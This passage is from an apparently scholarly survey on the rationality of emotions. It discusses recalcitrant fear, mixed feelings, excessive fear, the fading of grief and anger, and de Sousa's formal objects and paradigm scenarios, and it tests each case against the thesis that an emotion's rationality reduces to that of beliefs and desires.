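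Helm's own answer, which he restated in 2015, is that emotions involve a passive kind of assent. When Clara fears Fido, she feels that he is worth attending to and acting on, and this feeling commits her to a pattern of related attitudes, such as relief when he goes away. When she judges that he is harmless, she commits herself to the opposite evaluation. Her fault is that these two commitments conflict. This explains better than the comparison with illusions why we hold Clara's fear against her, since a pencil that looks bent does not commit anyone to anything.

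It is hard to say what passive assent is. Grzankowski observes that beliefs and assertions conflict too strongly with judgments, while perceptions, hopes and suppositions do not conflict with them in the required way. He knows of no familiar attitude other than emotion that conflicts with judgment to the right degree. Helm could reply that emotions might be unique in this respect. But then the term "passive assent" names the conflict between Clara's fear and her judgment but does little to explain it.

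### Whether recalcitrance is like weakness of will

A reductionist who doesn't want to attribute contradictory judgments to Clara can give a better reply, which is that Clara's judgment clashes with one of her desires. Solomon thought that the judgments in emotions include desires, as fear includes a desire to flee, and belief-desire theorists also make desires part of many emotions. On this view, Clara wants to get away from Fido even though she judges that there is no reason to. Her husband has no such desire, so the two are no longer a counterexample to the reduction thesis.

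On this account, Clara resembles a smoker who thinks it would be best not to have another cigarette and lights one anyway. He is irrational without contradicting himself. The piecemeal version of the thesis cannot explain his irrationality, because there may be nothing wrong with his judgment or his desire taken separately. The relational version seems able to explain it, because on that version rationality also depends on how attitudes fit together.

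Benbaji, in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013), develops the comparison with weakness of will, though not to defend reduction. On this view, recalcitrant emotions respond to reasons, but to inferior ones. The smoker has a reason to light up, since he will enjoy the cigarette. It is harder to find even an inferior reason for fearing a toothless dog. Clara's reason might be that a dog once bit her, or that dogs sometimes bite, but she knows that neither fact has any bearing on Fido.

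Whether the comparison helps the reductionist depends on what in Clara's case corresponds to lighting the cigarette. Wanting a cigarette he thinks he shouldn't have doesn't make the smoker weak-willed, just as a passing inclination doesn't make the man at the campfire irrational. If Clara's staying away from the party corresponds to lighting up, then her action is irrational, but her fear is no more irrational than a craving, and the reductionist ends up agreeing with Döring. If the fear corresponds to lighting up, as Benbaji proposes, then the fear itself conflicts with Clara's judgment. But the reduction thesis explains a fear's irrationality only by the other attitudes involved in it, so it can't appeal to a conflict between one of those attitudes and the fear.

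The reductionist might insist that Clara's desire is worse than a craving, because she wants to get away from Fido for the sake of safety although she knows that getting away would not make her any safer. This is like wanting an umbrella on a day that one knows will be dry. But suppose that Clara's husband also judges Fido harmless and wants to get away from him because he can't stand the dog's smell. There is nothing wrong with his desire. To distinguish Clara's desire from his, we have to say that she wants to get away from Fido as if from a danger. She doesn't believe that there is any danger, so her fear seems to give the desire this character. We would then be using the fear to explain what is wrong with the desire, when the reduction thesis requires us to explain what is wrong with the fear by what is wrong with the desire.

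*Identity-Based Irrationality and the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotions* (2026) argues that an emotion can be irrational because of a different conflict, between the evaluations that cause it and the deep beliefs and desires that make someone the person she is. A vet who has devoted her life to animals might experience this conflict if she is afraid of dogs. A reductionist can accommodate this kind of conflict more easily, as long as the evaluations are attitudes distinct from the emotion they cause. But it doesn't explain every case, because Clara can be irrationally afraid of Fido even if dogs have no place in her idea of herself.

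The stronger version of the reduction thesis therefore survives Clara's case only if either she believes that Fido is dangerous, despite the evidence of how she speaks and acts, or she isn't irrational until her fear affects what she does or how she reasons.

### Attitudes that cannot both be right

Grzankowski thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for a contradiction, or something a little weaker, between what Clara feels and what she judges. He begins instead by asking which judgments conflict with an emotion and which don't. Fear of Fido conflicts with judging that he isn't dangerous, but not with judging that he has never wronged anyone. This is because danger is the formal object of fear, so the first judgment denies that Fido has the property that would make fear of him fitting.

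If Fido is harmless, Clara's fear is unfitting, and if he is dangerous, her judgment that he is harmless is false. Either way, she has got something wrong. According to the general principle, which Grzankowski calls Misfit, someone who has an emotion about a thing while judging that it lacks the property that would make the emotion fitting is bound to violate a standard. The principle does not require the emotion to have content that can be true or false, so it would hold even if Clara's fear were directed simply at Fido, without representing him as being any particular way.

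Being bound to go wrong is not obviously the same as being irrational. A student who believes a false statement of arithmetic because a good teacher told her so is bound to be wrong, since the statement couldn't have been true, but we wouldn't call her irrational. Grzankowski could answer that we have to do the sum to discover the student's mistake, whereas we can tell that Clara has made one without knowing anything about Fido.

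If Misfit does capture the conflict, recalcitrant emotions are less useful for choosing between theories than many philosophers have hoped. They still count against theories that literally identify emotions with perceptions. A long-sighted person who visits an optician learns that her eyes work badly, not that her visual experiences are unfitting, so perceptions don't seem to be subject to the right kind of standard. Grzankowski thinks that plain feeling theories do even worse if they deny that emotions have objects or standards. He still rejects cognitivism because it attributes contradictory judgments to Clara. But most of the theories in between can accept Misfit, including those that describe emotions as construals, feelings of import or some other sort of attitude. Anyone who accepts Misfit without identifying fear with a judgment also gives up the reduction thesis, because one of the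 two standards that Clara can't jointly meet applies to her fear and not to her beliefs or desires.

Majeed doubts that the cases can settle even this much at present, partly because philosophers describe them too briefly. Clara's fear comes from a real attack, and Majeed finds such a fear far more reasonable than one with no such history. Some emotions arise without any evaluative judgment, and Majeed thinks that an emotion of this kind may be less irrational than one that also conflicts with a judgment. We cannot tell which sort we are judging from a one-sentence example about a dog or a spider.

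The other reason is that there are too many standards. Clara's fear might be irrational because it misrepresents Fido, because it fails to do what fear is for, or because facing Fido is unlike the situations from which people learn what fear is. Majeed adds Döring's two requirements, which makes five standards, and an emotion might violate each one in fact or only from the person's own point of view, which makes ten possibilities. The two points of view can give different results. If a man on safari wrongly takes a lion to be tame, his fear serves its biological function, although he may think it irrational. Our sense that something is wrong with Clara is too imprecise for us to know which of the ten possibilities we are responding to.

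Majeed thinks the problem might be solvable. He suggests that when an emotion and a judgment conflict, we are required to revise one of them, but he points out that this would leave us to explain why perceptions face no similar requirement. This doubt helps the reductionist a little. One clear counterexample would refute reductionism, but Clara's fear is a clear counterexample only if the fear itself strikes us as irrational, rather than what it might lead her to do.

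### When the emotion is right

So far, Clara has been right about Fido. Now suppose he is young and has all his teeth, and she judges him harmless only because her neighbour swears he is. Something about the way he stands frightens her, though she can't say what, and dogs that stand like that do bite. Her fear is still recalcitrant, but it is fitting, and her judgment is mistaken. Xiang (2025), in *Why Some Recalcitrant Emotions Are Not Irrational*, argues that in cases like this people should resolve the conflict by changing the belief.

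Jones sees reason to be glad that emotions do not always follow judgment, because if they did, they could never correct it. Her 2003 essay mentions what other philosophers have called "outlaw" emotions, which go against a person's considered views and can expose what is wrong with those views. Her examples are people whose views of women or of slaves were consistent but false, and whose feelings did not conform to them.

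Jones does not conclude that people should simply trust such feelings. She thinks that people who reflect on what they do cannot regard themselves as collections of mechanisms that happen to respond to the right things, as a thermostat responds to temperature without understanding why it should. They try to act on considerations that they recognise as reasons. So when Clara's fear persists, she has grounds to look again at Fido, but she still has to decide for herself whether the neighbour is right.

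Jones borrows another example from Nomy Arpaly. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but once she has begun, she feels restless and sad. She sees no grounds for these feelings, but they are responses to how badly the programme suits her talents and character. A reductionist could say that Emily had noticed the mismatch and formed beliefs about it without realising, but we would need evidence of those beliefs other than the feelings themselves. If her feelings were only as reasonable as the beliefs she would have acknowledged at the time, they were as groundless as she thought. Emily leaves the programme against her own judgment and later comes to understand why she was unhappy there. Looking back, she thinks it was irrational to have believed for so long that she belonged there, but not to have quit.

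## Mixed feelings, intensity and duration

Clara's fear conflicts with her judgment. Emotions can also conflict with one another without anything being wrong with the person who has them. In a 1980 paper, Greenspan discussed someone who is both glad and sorry that a friend and rival has won. Wringe's *Ambivalence for Cognitivists* gives a version in which Patricia hopes to become chair of her department but hears that the post has gone to Ian, her friendly rival. She is disappointed and happy at the same time.

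### Glad and sorry at once

Suppose Patricia's happiness is the judgment that Ian's appointment is good, all things considered, and her disappointment is the judgment that it is bad, all things considered. The two judgments can't both be true, and her evidence can't support both. A judgmentalist who understands emotions this way has to say that at least one of her feelings is unreasonable.

Greenspan thinks both may be reasonable. "Irrational" is usually a term of reproach, and there seems to be nothing to reproach Patricia for. Wringe suggests that her mixed response may be more adequate than an unmixed one, which would count against the objection that we excuse her only because few people would do better. She would be overlooking her own claim to the post if she were only happy, and Ian's if she were only disappointed.

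If Patricia has some evidence that Ian will be a good chair and some that he won't, we expect her to weigh all of it and either reach one view or suspend judgment. Greenspan holds that an emotion doesn't have to take account of all the evidence at once. On the "perspectival" account in her *Emotions, Rationality, and Mind/Body* (2003), an emotion is reasonable if a significant part of the evidence would warrant believing its evaluation. Patricia's years of preparation would support the belief that the result is bad, while Ian's merits and his delight would support the belief that it is good. A reasonable emotion is acceptable but not required, so Greenspan would also allow Patricia to feel only one of the two emotions, or neither, which makes her account more lenient than Wringe's suggestion.

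This standard would be far too easy to meet if any evidence at all counted as significant. Clara was once bitten by a dog, and that alone might seem to support her fear of Fido. Greenspan therefore requires the evidence to be worth holding in mind, which she thinks depends partly on practical considerations. For example, we may demand less evidence for anger if we see it as healthy self-assertion than if we see it as merely destructive. Karen Jones adds that a person's emotional history matters, so a man who has always been quick to take offence might need better evidence than his placid brother.

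D'Arms asked Greenspan at a conference why an emotion's usefulness should affect its appropriateness. She answered that by appropriateness she means fit with reasons to give a thought one's attention, not something like truth. The answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the benefits of anger have no bearing on whether anybody did anything wrong.

### Whether the two feelings really conflict

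The contradiction disappears if Patricia's feelings are evaluations of different things. She might be disappointed that she won't get to run the department, and happy that Ian's hard work has paid off. Wringe attributes this kind of reply to Tappolet, who uses it to defend the perceptual theory. Judgmentalists can use it too, because a person can consistently judge that an event is good in one way and bad in another, just as she can judge that a car is fast and expensive.

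Calabi and Santambrogio reject this reply. They argue that some emotions about the very same object are contrary in the same sense that judgments are, but that having both is not irrational because the logic of emotions differs from the logic of belief.

Wringe objects that the reply leaves out how ambivalence feels. In the story of the Cid, Ximene loves Rodrigo but comes to hate him as well after he accidentally kills her father. When she has both emotions in mind together, she feels something she would not feel if she loved him on some days and hated him on others. That experience seems to call for resolution, as a discord in music does, although it need not be unpleasant. But the thought that a situation is good in some respects and bad in others is not unsettling.

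To explain the tension, Wringe borrows an idea from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who held that an emotion involves judging both that something good or bad is present and that a certain response to it is appropriate. Chrysippus called these responses "expansion" and "contraction", which Wringe takes to cover ways of expressing emotion such as cheering and weeping. Patricia judges cheering appropriate insofar as something good has happened, and weeping appropriate insofar as something bad has. These judgments are consistent, so she is not irrational, but she can hardly cheer and weep at once.

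This is an ingenious defence of the view that emotions are judgments, but it helps the reductionist less than it seems to. Patricia's second kind of judgment is about which responses her situation merits, so whether it is true depends on a standard for when cheering and weeping are merited. The reductionist had hoped to need only standards for beliefs and desires.

Belief-desire theorists have a simpler explanation. Patricia wants the post and also wants Ian to do well, and a single event has frustrated one desire and satisfied the other. Nobody is irrational merely for having desires that can't all be satisfied, and such desires pull a person in different directions, which would account for the tension. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, define ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire and argue that it is sometimes appropriate. (Anyone who agrees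 with Gustafson that it is irrational to desire what one believes to be impossible will have to condemn Patricia's disappointment, but that seems to be a reason for disagreeing with Gustafson.)

David Pugmire argues that nobody can be wholeheartedly ambivalent. On an ordinary day most people report feeling either happy or sad, but many students who are graduating or moving out of their dormitories report feeling both. Such reports make it hard to deny that mixed feelings occur, though they may not show that both feelings are wholehearted. Zosa (2026), in *Mixed Feelings Towards Values*, defends genuinely mixed feelings by treating emotions as felt attitudes of favour or disfavour towards values. If this is right, Patricia's feelings respond to the values themselves, and her desires don't make them reasonable. But her case doesn't establish this, because her desires explain the reasonableness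 of her feelings equally well. The case does refute the view that emotions are all-things-considered judgments, but it is compatible with both the piecemeal and the relational versions of the reduction thesis.

### Waiting for a medical result

Greenspan also considers someone waiting for the result of a medical test. Suppose the patient's evidence puts the chance of bad news at 5 per cent. She should then be 5 per cent confident that the news will be bad. If she were 40 per cent confident by the evening, without learning anything new, she would be making a mistake.

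Her emotions are less constrained. She may be somewhat worried, because tests like this sometimes find something serious, or hopeful, because they usually don't. She may also put the matter out of her mind until the doctor rings. None of these responses is a mistake, and she can move from one to another during the day without new evidence. Her hope and worry also don't have to be in a ratio of 95 to 5.

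This is a problem for the view that an emotion is appropriate only if the corresponding belief would be warranted. A 5 per cent chance does not warrant the belief that the news will be bad, so if that belief corresponds to worry, her worry is inappropriate. A defender of the view can say that the corresponding belief is only that the news may be bad. Her evidence warrants this belief and equally warrants the belief that the news may be good, so both worry and hope are appropriate.

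The reductionist can adopt this answer because the patient has both beliefs. Suppose that she is worried and another patient with the same beliefs and desires is hopeful. The reduction thesis implies that the two patients are equally rational, and Greenspan would agree. So the example refutes neither version of the thesis, though it shows that one set of reasonable attitudes can permit more than one emotion.

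Greenspan thinks it would be irrational for the patient in her example to be seized with fear, because the patient has no grounds for holding the evidence of danger in mind with that intensity. The belief that the news may be bad can't alone explain why worry is reasonable and terror is not, since the news may be bad whether the chance is 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

### Terror and unease

Two patients, Ruth and Sam, are waiting for results of the same test. Both are 5 per cent confident of bad news, on the same good evidence, and both want very much to be well. Sam is uneasy, and Ruth is terrified. Unlike Clara, Ruth thinks there is something to fear. She has the right emotion about the right thing, but too much of it. D'Arms and Jacobson would say her fear fits in shape but not in size. Na'aman (2021), in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, illustrates the difference with spilt milk.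 Regret has the wrong shape if the milk is still in the bottle, because there is nothing to regret. Once the milk is on the floor, regret has the right shape, but crying is too much.

A reductionist will suspect that Ruth's beliefs or desires actually differ from Sam's. Suppose the strength of a fear equals how likely the person thinks the harm is multiplied by how much she minds it. If both patients are 5 per cent confident of bad news and mind the illness to degree 100, their fear should have a strength of 0.05 × 100 = 5. For Ruth's fear to reach 60, she would have to be 60 per cent confident of bad news, or mind the illness to degree 1,200. The numbers are arbitrary and the true formula may be more complicated, but any formula that uses only beliefs and desires will give the same result for two people with the same beliefs and desires.

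Sometimes the suspicion will be right. If Ruth says "5 per cent" but rewrites her will and cancels her summer holiday, she probably expects the worst. If she has small children and Sam has none, she may have more to lose. But we can suppose Ruth and Sam are alike in these respects too. They make the same plans, would accept the same bets on the result, and would put up with equally unpleasant treatment to avoid the illness. Ruth's terror is then the only evidence that she thinks bad news more likely or minds it more, so the reductionist would be inferring the extra belief or desire from the emotion it was supposed to explain.

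The degree of danger Ruth perceives doesn't help either. If this means how great she judges the danger to be, she agrees with Sam that it is small. If it means how dangerous her situation feels to her, it is hard to distinguish from how afraid she is, and under the thesis, we can't explain the rationality of her fear by citing the fear itself.

The reductionist could instead deny that Ruth is less rational than Sam. Perhaps she has a nervous temperament or has drunk too much coffee, and her terror is just unease with a pounding heart, where the pounding is neither rational nor irrational. This is plausible if her terror consists only of bodily agitation, but less so if she also can't read, talk to her family or think of anything but the test. We criticise people for giving something more attention than it deserves, and attention is neither a belief nor a desire. When Ruth says she is making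 too much of this, she seems to be admitting a fault of that kind.

A 5 per cent chance of illness does not merit a precise amount of fear, so a pair of patients counts against the thesis only if the fear of one of them is clearly outside the reasonable range. (Whether reasons for an emotion have weights that add up to a required strength is a separate dispute.) Krister Bykvist argues that the proper strength of an emotion depends not only on how bad its object is but also on a kind of distance between the person and the object. A daughter should grieve more than a neighbour, even if they agree about how bad the death is. The reductionist can explain that difference by the daughter's love and her desires, but cannot explain the difference between Ruth and Sam in this way, since each fears the same illness in his or her own case.

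If a case like Ruth's is possible, it refutes both versions of the thesis. Her fear is out of proportion, even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs and desires, taken singly or together.

### Grief that fades while the loss remains

Berislav Marušić's mother died suddenly in November 2007, when she was 55. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, recalls that he felt intense grief and thought he would never fully recover, but that within a few weeks he was living much as he had before. He did not stop loving her. He sets out his puzzle in four claims that all seem true:

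1. Grief is a response to reasons.
2. His reason for grief was that his mother had died.
3. Her death does not change over time.
4. It is not wrong for him to grieve less over time.

If the reason for his grief is still there, it is hard to see how he can grieve less without failing to respond to that reason. People often tell him that he had to do his job and look after his children. But these are the wrong kind of reason for grieving less, because they don't show that he has lost any less. Marušić thinks the puzzle is most vivid for mourners who look ahead. It seems to them that when their grief ends they will have stopped caring, so they don't simply look forward to its end as they would to the end of an illness.

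Dan Moller had already argued, in his 2007 paper "Love and Death", that our resilience is a kind of blindness to what we have lost. He imagines two alien species. The Super-resilient would go through fire for their husbands and wives, but when a spouse drops dead in front of them, they shrug and see what is on television. The Sub-resilient feel the loss as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. Human beings are somewhere in between, and Moller thinks we resemble the Super-resilient more than we would like to admit. In a 2017 essay he argued that as long as we love the dead person it is never fitting to recover from grief, even if there are practical or moral reasons to do so. (Some philosophers doubt that people really recover as quickly as the research he relies on suggests.)

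Suppose that ten years after her husband's funeral, a widow still feels a faint sadness. According to Moller, it is much too weak for her loss, although her original grief was not. If her beliefs and desires are unchanged, her two emotions differ in rationality although her attitudes are the same, which would refute both versions of the thesis. Her case is the reverse of Ruth's, since she feels too little. Two other cases may seem to suit the reductionist. Grief as strong as it was at the funeral would still be rational, since her beliefs and her love are the same, and if her grief had vanished completely, there would be no emotion left to assess.

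Nussbaum denies that the attitudes stay the same. After her mother died, she would be about to telephone her and then remember. Later she no longer expected to see her at Thanksgiving or to buy her presents on trips abroad. She came to think of her mother as someone who had been a central part of her life, and she says that the fading of grief consists in large part of this change of judgment. Her account is compatible with the reduction thesis, because her judgments change as her grief fades.

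Marušić agrees that people adjust in these ways but thinks these adjustments can't explain enough. He was grieving over his mother's death, not over how unexpected it was. Although she came to matter less in his life, his grief faded much faster than his love. He also asks why her no longer being central to his life should be a reason to grieve less. When she missed the birth of her grandchildren, that seemed to be one more thing to grieve about.

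*On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object* points out, in reply to Moller and Marušić, that how much has changed depends partly on what grief is about. If grief is about the fact that a loss occurred, as Moller thinks, its object will never change. But if grief is about a relationship that death has transformed, as Cholbi thinks, its object may change for years. A mourner's beliefs would normally change with the object, and the reductionist could cite those beliefs to explain why she grieves less.

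### Marušić's double vision

Marušić rejects Moller's conclusion because he thinks that someone who grieves too much is stuck and no longer responds to her reasons. But he can't find a satisfactory explanation of why the reasons expire.

The passing of time can't explain why grief can reasonably end. If you woke from a coma after a car accident and learned that your mother had died in it, you would not be relieved to hear that it happened ten years ago. A more promising explanation seems to be that grief is a process of healing, which ends when the mourner has recovered. Marušić objects that the mourner would then be attending to herself, as a doctor might, whereas her grief is about the person who died. Others describe grief as psychological work, but work such as weeding a garden removes the reason for doing it, and grieving doesn't remove the reason for grief.

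Marušić concludes that mourners have an unavoidable "double vision". They are aware both of their loss, which gives them no reason to stop grieving, and of going through a process that will end, but they can't combine the two points of view. According to the New Books Network, his 2022 book *On the Temporality of Emotions* presents this "puzzle of accommodation" as a general feature of our mental lives.

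If Marušić is right that a person who grieves too long fails to respond to reasons, the reduction thesis faces a problem. The same intense grief would be rational in the first month and irrational in the tenth year, even if the mourner's beliefs and her love had not changed. But since he can find only reasons of the wrong kind for the change, the reductionist may answer that very long grief is bad for people without being irrational. The puzzle would then show only that someone can stop grieving while still judging that she has lost a person she loves. That refutes the view that grief simply is such a judgment, but it doesn't refute either version of the reduction thesis.

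### Anger after an apology

Anger raises the same puzzle, since an apology can't undo a wrong. Agnes Callard argued in a 2017 essay that a person who has been wronged has a reason to be angry forever. But according to Na'aman, she also holds that the victim may rationally stop caring about the wrong once the wrongdoer has acknowledged it and the two have restored their moral relationship. Marušić says she defended a less compromising view in several talks before rejecting it.

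Callard's account is compatible with the reduction thesis. If a man forgives his sister for lying to him, he still believes that she lied and that it was wrong, but he no longer minds. Since one of his attitudes has changed, the rationality of his anger can also change under the thesis. The account is a problem only for a judgmentalist who thinks that his belief about the lie is enough to determine whether his anger is rational.

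Pamela Hieronymi's account is even easier for the reductionist to accept. She holds that resentment is a protest against the threat that a past wrong still poses, and that a genuine apology removes this threat. The man should then stop resenting the lie because he no longer believes it threatens him.

### Emotions that use themselves up

Na'aman thinks the whole debate rests on the mistaken assumption that an emotion stays fitting as long as the facts that supported it remain. He argues that whether an emotion is fitting depends on its duration as well as its shape and size. A moderately funny joke merits amusement, but not for a week. Some emotions are "rationally self-consuming", meaning that they become less fitting the longer they last.

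After a year of grieving, a widow's reason for grief is still her husband's death. Na'aman calls the length of her grief a background condition, which affects how much grief that reason supports but isn't itself a reason to grieve less. He compares it to marriage. A great artist's achievements give the artist's husband a reason to be proud, but they don't give a stranger one. The husband is proud of the achievements, and the marriage is the condition that makes his pride fitting.

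Other emotions become more fitting with time. It would be unfitting to love someone you met last week as you love someone you have known for twenty years. Na'aman points out that a private detective could learn just as much about a person, and it still wouldn't be fitting for him to love her that way. He concludes that we often have to judge an emotion by its place in a longer process, and that in some processes the steps matter for their own sake. If you only want to have a cake, you can bake it or buy it, but you can't win a basketball game without playing it. If a pill made the widow calm and cheerful on the morning after the funeral, she would not have reached the state that mourners reach by grieving, even if she felt exactly as they do.

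This answers part of Marušić's complaint, because the process Na'aman describes consists of responses to the loss, not just the healing of an injury. But a mourner who imagines being calm next year may still see only indifference in that calm. Na'aman's explanation of why it will be fitting may not convince her while she is grieving.

Na'aman's *Emotions and Process Rationality* gives another argument for assessing processes, adapted from Abelard Podgorski's work on rational delay. Responding to reasons takes time. A woman who has just heard that her brother is dead may understand the news and feel nothing for a minute without being irrational. If she still felt nothing a year later, we might wonder whether she had taken it in.

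If the length of an emotion affects whether it is fitting, both versions of the reduction thesis are false. The widow might have the same beliefs and desires in the tenth year as in the first month, though equally intense grief would no longer fit. Adding her past beliefs and desires would not help the reductionist if, as Na'aman holds, what matters is how long she has been grieving, because her past grief is not one of the other attitudes that the reductionist can cite.

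Na'aman's main example does not quite establish this. A man learns from a letter that a friend died long ago. Na'aman says that the man's grief may fittingly fade later than the grief of people who heard at once, which shows that the date of the death is not what matters. But the man began to believe that his friend was dead only when he read the letter, so a reductionist can say that the length of time he has had the belief is what matters.

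We can separate the two with a case in which the belief comes long before the grief. Suppose a widow spends the first year after her husband's death heavily sedated. She knows that he is dead, but she feels nothing. When she stops taking the drugs, she begins to grieve as intensely as other widows did in their first month. It would be harsh to tell her that her grief comes a year too late. If her grief is fitting, then how long she has grieved matters in a way that how long she has known does not. The reductionist could still look for some other difference, such as habits and expectations that she had no chance to revise while sedated.

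Other philosophers remain closer to Moller. *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* defends the sceptical view that our changing emotions often make no sense and that we suffer from a kind of blindness. Critics may object that this view would require people to mourn all their lives. The reply is that human psychology leaves us little choice about how long we grieve, and that we are free to act on practical reasons for recovering even if our grief is still fitting.

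Na'aman and the sceptics disagree about which grief is unfitting. Na'aman would criticise a widow who still grieves as intensely after ten years as she did at the funeral, and the sceptics would criticise one who feels only a faint sadness by then. But both find fault with how long or how strongly a widow grieves, and her beliefs and desires may not explain that fault. To resist both, the reductionist has to show that her beliefs or desires have changed enough to account for the fault, or deny that either widow is making a mistake.

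## Accounts that give emotions standards of their own

Ruth's terror at a 5 per cent risk seems excessive even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs and desires. If it is excessive, she is failing to meet some other standard, and philosophers who reject the reduction thesis need to say what it is. Ronald de Sousa gave one of the first detailed answers in *The rationality of emotions* (1979). He complained that decision theorists had worked out how to assess desires and actions against a background of beliefs and other desires, but had left emotions no role except to disrupt the process. Philosophers friendlier to emotion often did no better. They placed emotions beyond rational criticism because they assumed that reason only calculates means and that emotions help to settle our ends.

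### What it takes for an emotion to succeed

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), de Sousa uses formal objects, such as danger in the case of fear, to say when a mental state succeeds. Müller, in *Minimal Rationality*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions in these terms. The formal object of belief is truth, so a belief that it will rain succeeds if it will rain. The formal object of desire is goodness, so a desire for rain succeeds if rain would be good. Fear succeeds if its object is dangerous, and admiration if its object is admirable. *The Rationalities of Emotion* (2016) defends a similar principle, that each emotion has a standard which depends on what that emotion is.

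A reductionist might say that fear's standard just combines those of belief and desire. On this view, a danger is something bad that is likely enough to happen, so fear succeeds when we have a true belief about what is likely and a good desire to avoid it. But as D'Arms's example of the cherry showed, we would still have to decide which harms are likely enough and bad enough to merit fear, and that is a question about fear.

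De Sousa has other reasons for not treating emotions as beliefs or desires. We can assess fear of a dog or admiration for a friend, although neither has a proposition as its object. He also thinks rational beliefs come from reasoning, whereas emotions are more like perceptions. In his chapter of *Thinking about Feeling*, he adds that desires combine with beliefs to explain what people do, but most complex emotions prescribe no particular action. A performance may move someone to tears without making her want to do anything.

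The same chapter discusses Epicurus's argument that nobody should fear her own death, because she will not be there to experience it. De Sousa replies that Epicurus begs the question by assuming that to fear something is to fear experiencing it. Two people could agree that death ends all experience, and want equally to go on living, but still disagree about whether death merits fear. A judgmentalist will say that they disagree about whether death is bad. Perhaps they do, but they could also agree that it is bad and disagree about whether the right response is fear or only regret.

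De Sousa thinks emotions mainly direct attention. A person knows far more than she can review before acting, and she can't find out which facts are irrelevant by going through them all. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that goes on considering everything it knows while a bomb ticks beside it. De Sousa hypothesizes that emotions help us avoid this problem by temporarily shutting out other information so that a few things stand out. In *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, Majeed doubts that shutting out information is essential. An emotion can make something stand out just by presenting it as good or bad, even if the person's other knowledge influences the emotion. Ignoring what one knows makes the process quicker and easier, but it also helps explain why emotions sometimes hinder reasoning.

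Majeed treats all this as a matter of strategic rationality, which seems right. It explains why people are better off with emotions than without them, but not which fears are fitting.

### Minimal rationality

Clara's fear of toothless Fido does not succeed, because he is not dangerous. De Sousa also describes a much lower standard, which he calls minimal rationality. A mental state counts as an attitude only if it is rational under at least one true description. He borrows an example from W. V. Quine, who held that a translator should not report a speaker as believing something of the form "p and not p", because nobody could intelligibly take that to be true. Donald Davidson wanted interpreters to assume that most of a person's beliefs are true, but de Sousa asks them to assume only that the beliefs are not absurd.

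Clara's fear meets this standard. Fido strikes her as dangerous, so her state makes sense as fear even though it is a poor response to him. Müller thinks it would be incoherent for a man to say, for example, that he fears a cushion, but not because it seems even slightly dangerous. We would conclude that he wasn't really afraid of it, or that he hadn't told us everything.

Müller asks whether minimal rationality consists in coherence or in responding to reasons. De Sousa says that rationality "never prescribes, but only constrains", which suggests that it only forbids incoherence. Someone who fears a dog while judging it harmless is incoherent, but could become coherent by giving up either the fear or the judgment. On the other reading, an emotion is minimally rational because it responds to at least an apparent reason for it. Müller prefers this reading because de Sousa also says that whatever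 moves someone to fear a dog, such as its aggressive manner, must make the fear intelligible. The dog's manner does this because it looks like a sign of danger, not because fearing the dog would make the person more coherent.

De Sousa himself seems reluctant to count formal objects as reasons. In 2011 he called them the "most trivial possible reason" for an attitude, and said that someone who explains a belief with "because it's true" is in effect only repeating that she believes it. Müller replies that "because I believe it" would not explain why she believes it, whereas "because it's true" is a proper answer, though not an informative one.

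The choice between the two readings matters if we want to tell Clara she ought to change. Müller argues that people cannot respond in the right way to a bare demand for coherence. The clash between Clara's fear and her judgment is not evidence about Fido, so it can't be her reason to stop fearing him or to start thinking he is dangerous.

Requiring people to respond to apparent reasons raises a different problem, because an apparent reason may not be a real one. Müller, drawing on work by Kurt Sylvan, replies with the example of Gerhard, who leads an underground band in East Germany. One of his bandmates dresses as a secret policeman and offers Gerhard permission to travel abroad if he informs on the others. Gerhard agrees. He doesn't betray anyone to the police, but he has still failed to respect his friendships, so the apparent reason to refuse gave him a real one. Müller suggests that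 we should respect truth, danger and other formal objects in a similar way. This is less convincing for fear than for loyalty. A swimmer who stays calm beside a replica shark that she thinks is real may be careless of her life, but it is hard to see how she disrespects danger.

### Paradigm scenarios

Minimal rationality rules out very little, and people cannot learn from the standard of success which things are dangerous or shameful. De Sousa thinks people learn this from what he calls paradigm scenarios. Babies smile and cry before these responses are about anything. As their carers react, babies come to associate each response with a typical story about what prompts it, and the story becomes a standard for when the emotion is appropriate. Culture and literature may later modify it. De Sousa reports that his five-year-old's teacher could already see most of adult social life among the children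 at day care, some of whom jealously demanded exclusive attention.

De Sousa uses jealousy as a central example, and defends it against feminist critics. The scenario for jealousy is "being robbed by another of vital physical attention". A child first encounters such situations with the people who look after him, and a monogamous culture then shapes what he feels about lovers. De Sousa holds that jealousy is appropriate in such situations because it gets its meaning from them. On this account, we assess a jealous man by asking whether his situation matches the scenario, not whether he has reasoned well from his evidence, as we would with a belief, or whether it would be good for him to get what he wants, as we would with a desire.

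Greenspan objects that this shows at most that jealousy is sometimes appropriate. She imagines a man at a party who feels a moment of jealous anger when his wife exchanges glances with another man. He knows that the other man is her colleague and that the two are reacting to somebody else's professional blunder. The scene resembles the scenario closely enough to explain why he is jealous, but his jealousy is inappropriate. Greenspan argues that to explain why it is inappropriate, we have to ask what the glance meant, what he is entitled to expect from his wife, and whether she is likely to disappoint him. In effect, we are asking whether a proposition is true, namely that someone is robbing him of attention or is about to.

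Her other objection is that the scenario itself may be distorted. If the man grew up among husbands who thought their wives owed them every smile, he may have learned jealousy from situations in which nobody had robbed the husbands, because the smiles had never belonged to them.

De Sousa could answer this with a rule from his 1979 paper, that people should make their emotions appropriate to the widest range of scenarios available to them. The man at the party has probably exchanged many innocent glances himself, and his jealousy should make sense in light of those occasions too. De Sousa also considers whether literature can provide scenarios that apply to people's own lives. But someone can know many scenarios that all contain the same mistake, especially if he learned them in one place. To correct them, he would have to ask how much attention husbands and wives owe each other, and he may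 not be able to answer that from the scenarios he knows.

He has a better reply to the objection about propositions. In a note on psychoanalysis, he distinguishes two ways of using a scenario. An analyst may recognise a patient's problem as a typical one and infer its implications from the standard account, or she may feel an emotion that seems to come from the scenario and let it guide her inferences. The man at the party applies his scenario by feeling jealous, without stating any proposition to himself. Greenspan can accept this, because she thinks we need a proposition to assess his jealousy but doesn't think he has to believe it. For the same reason, her objection does not help the reductionist, who has to cite beliefs the man actually holds.

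### Justifiable emotions without beliefs

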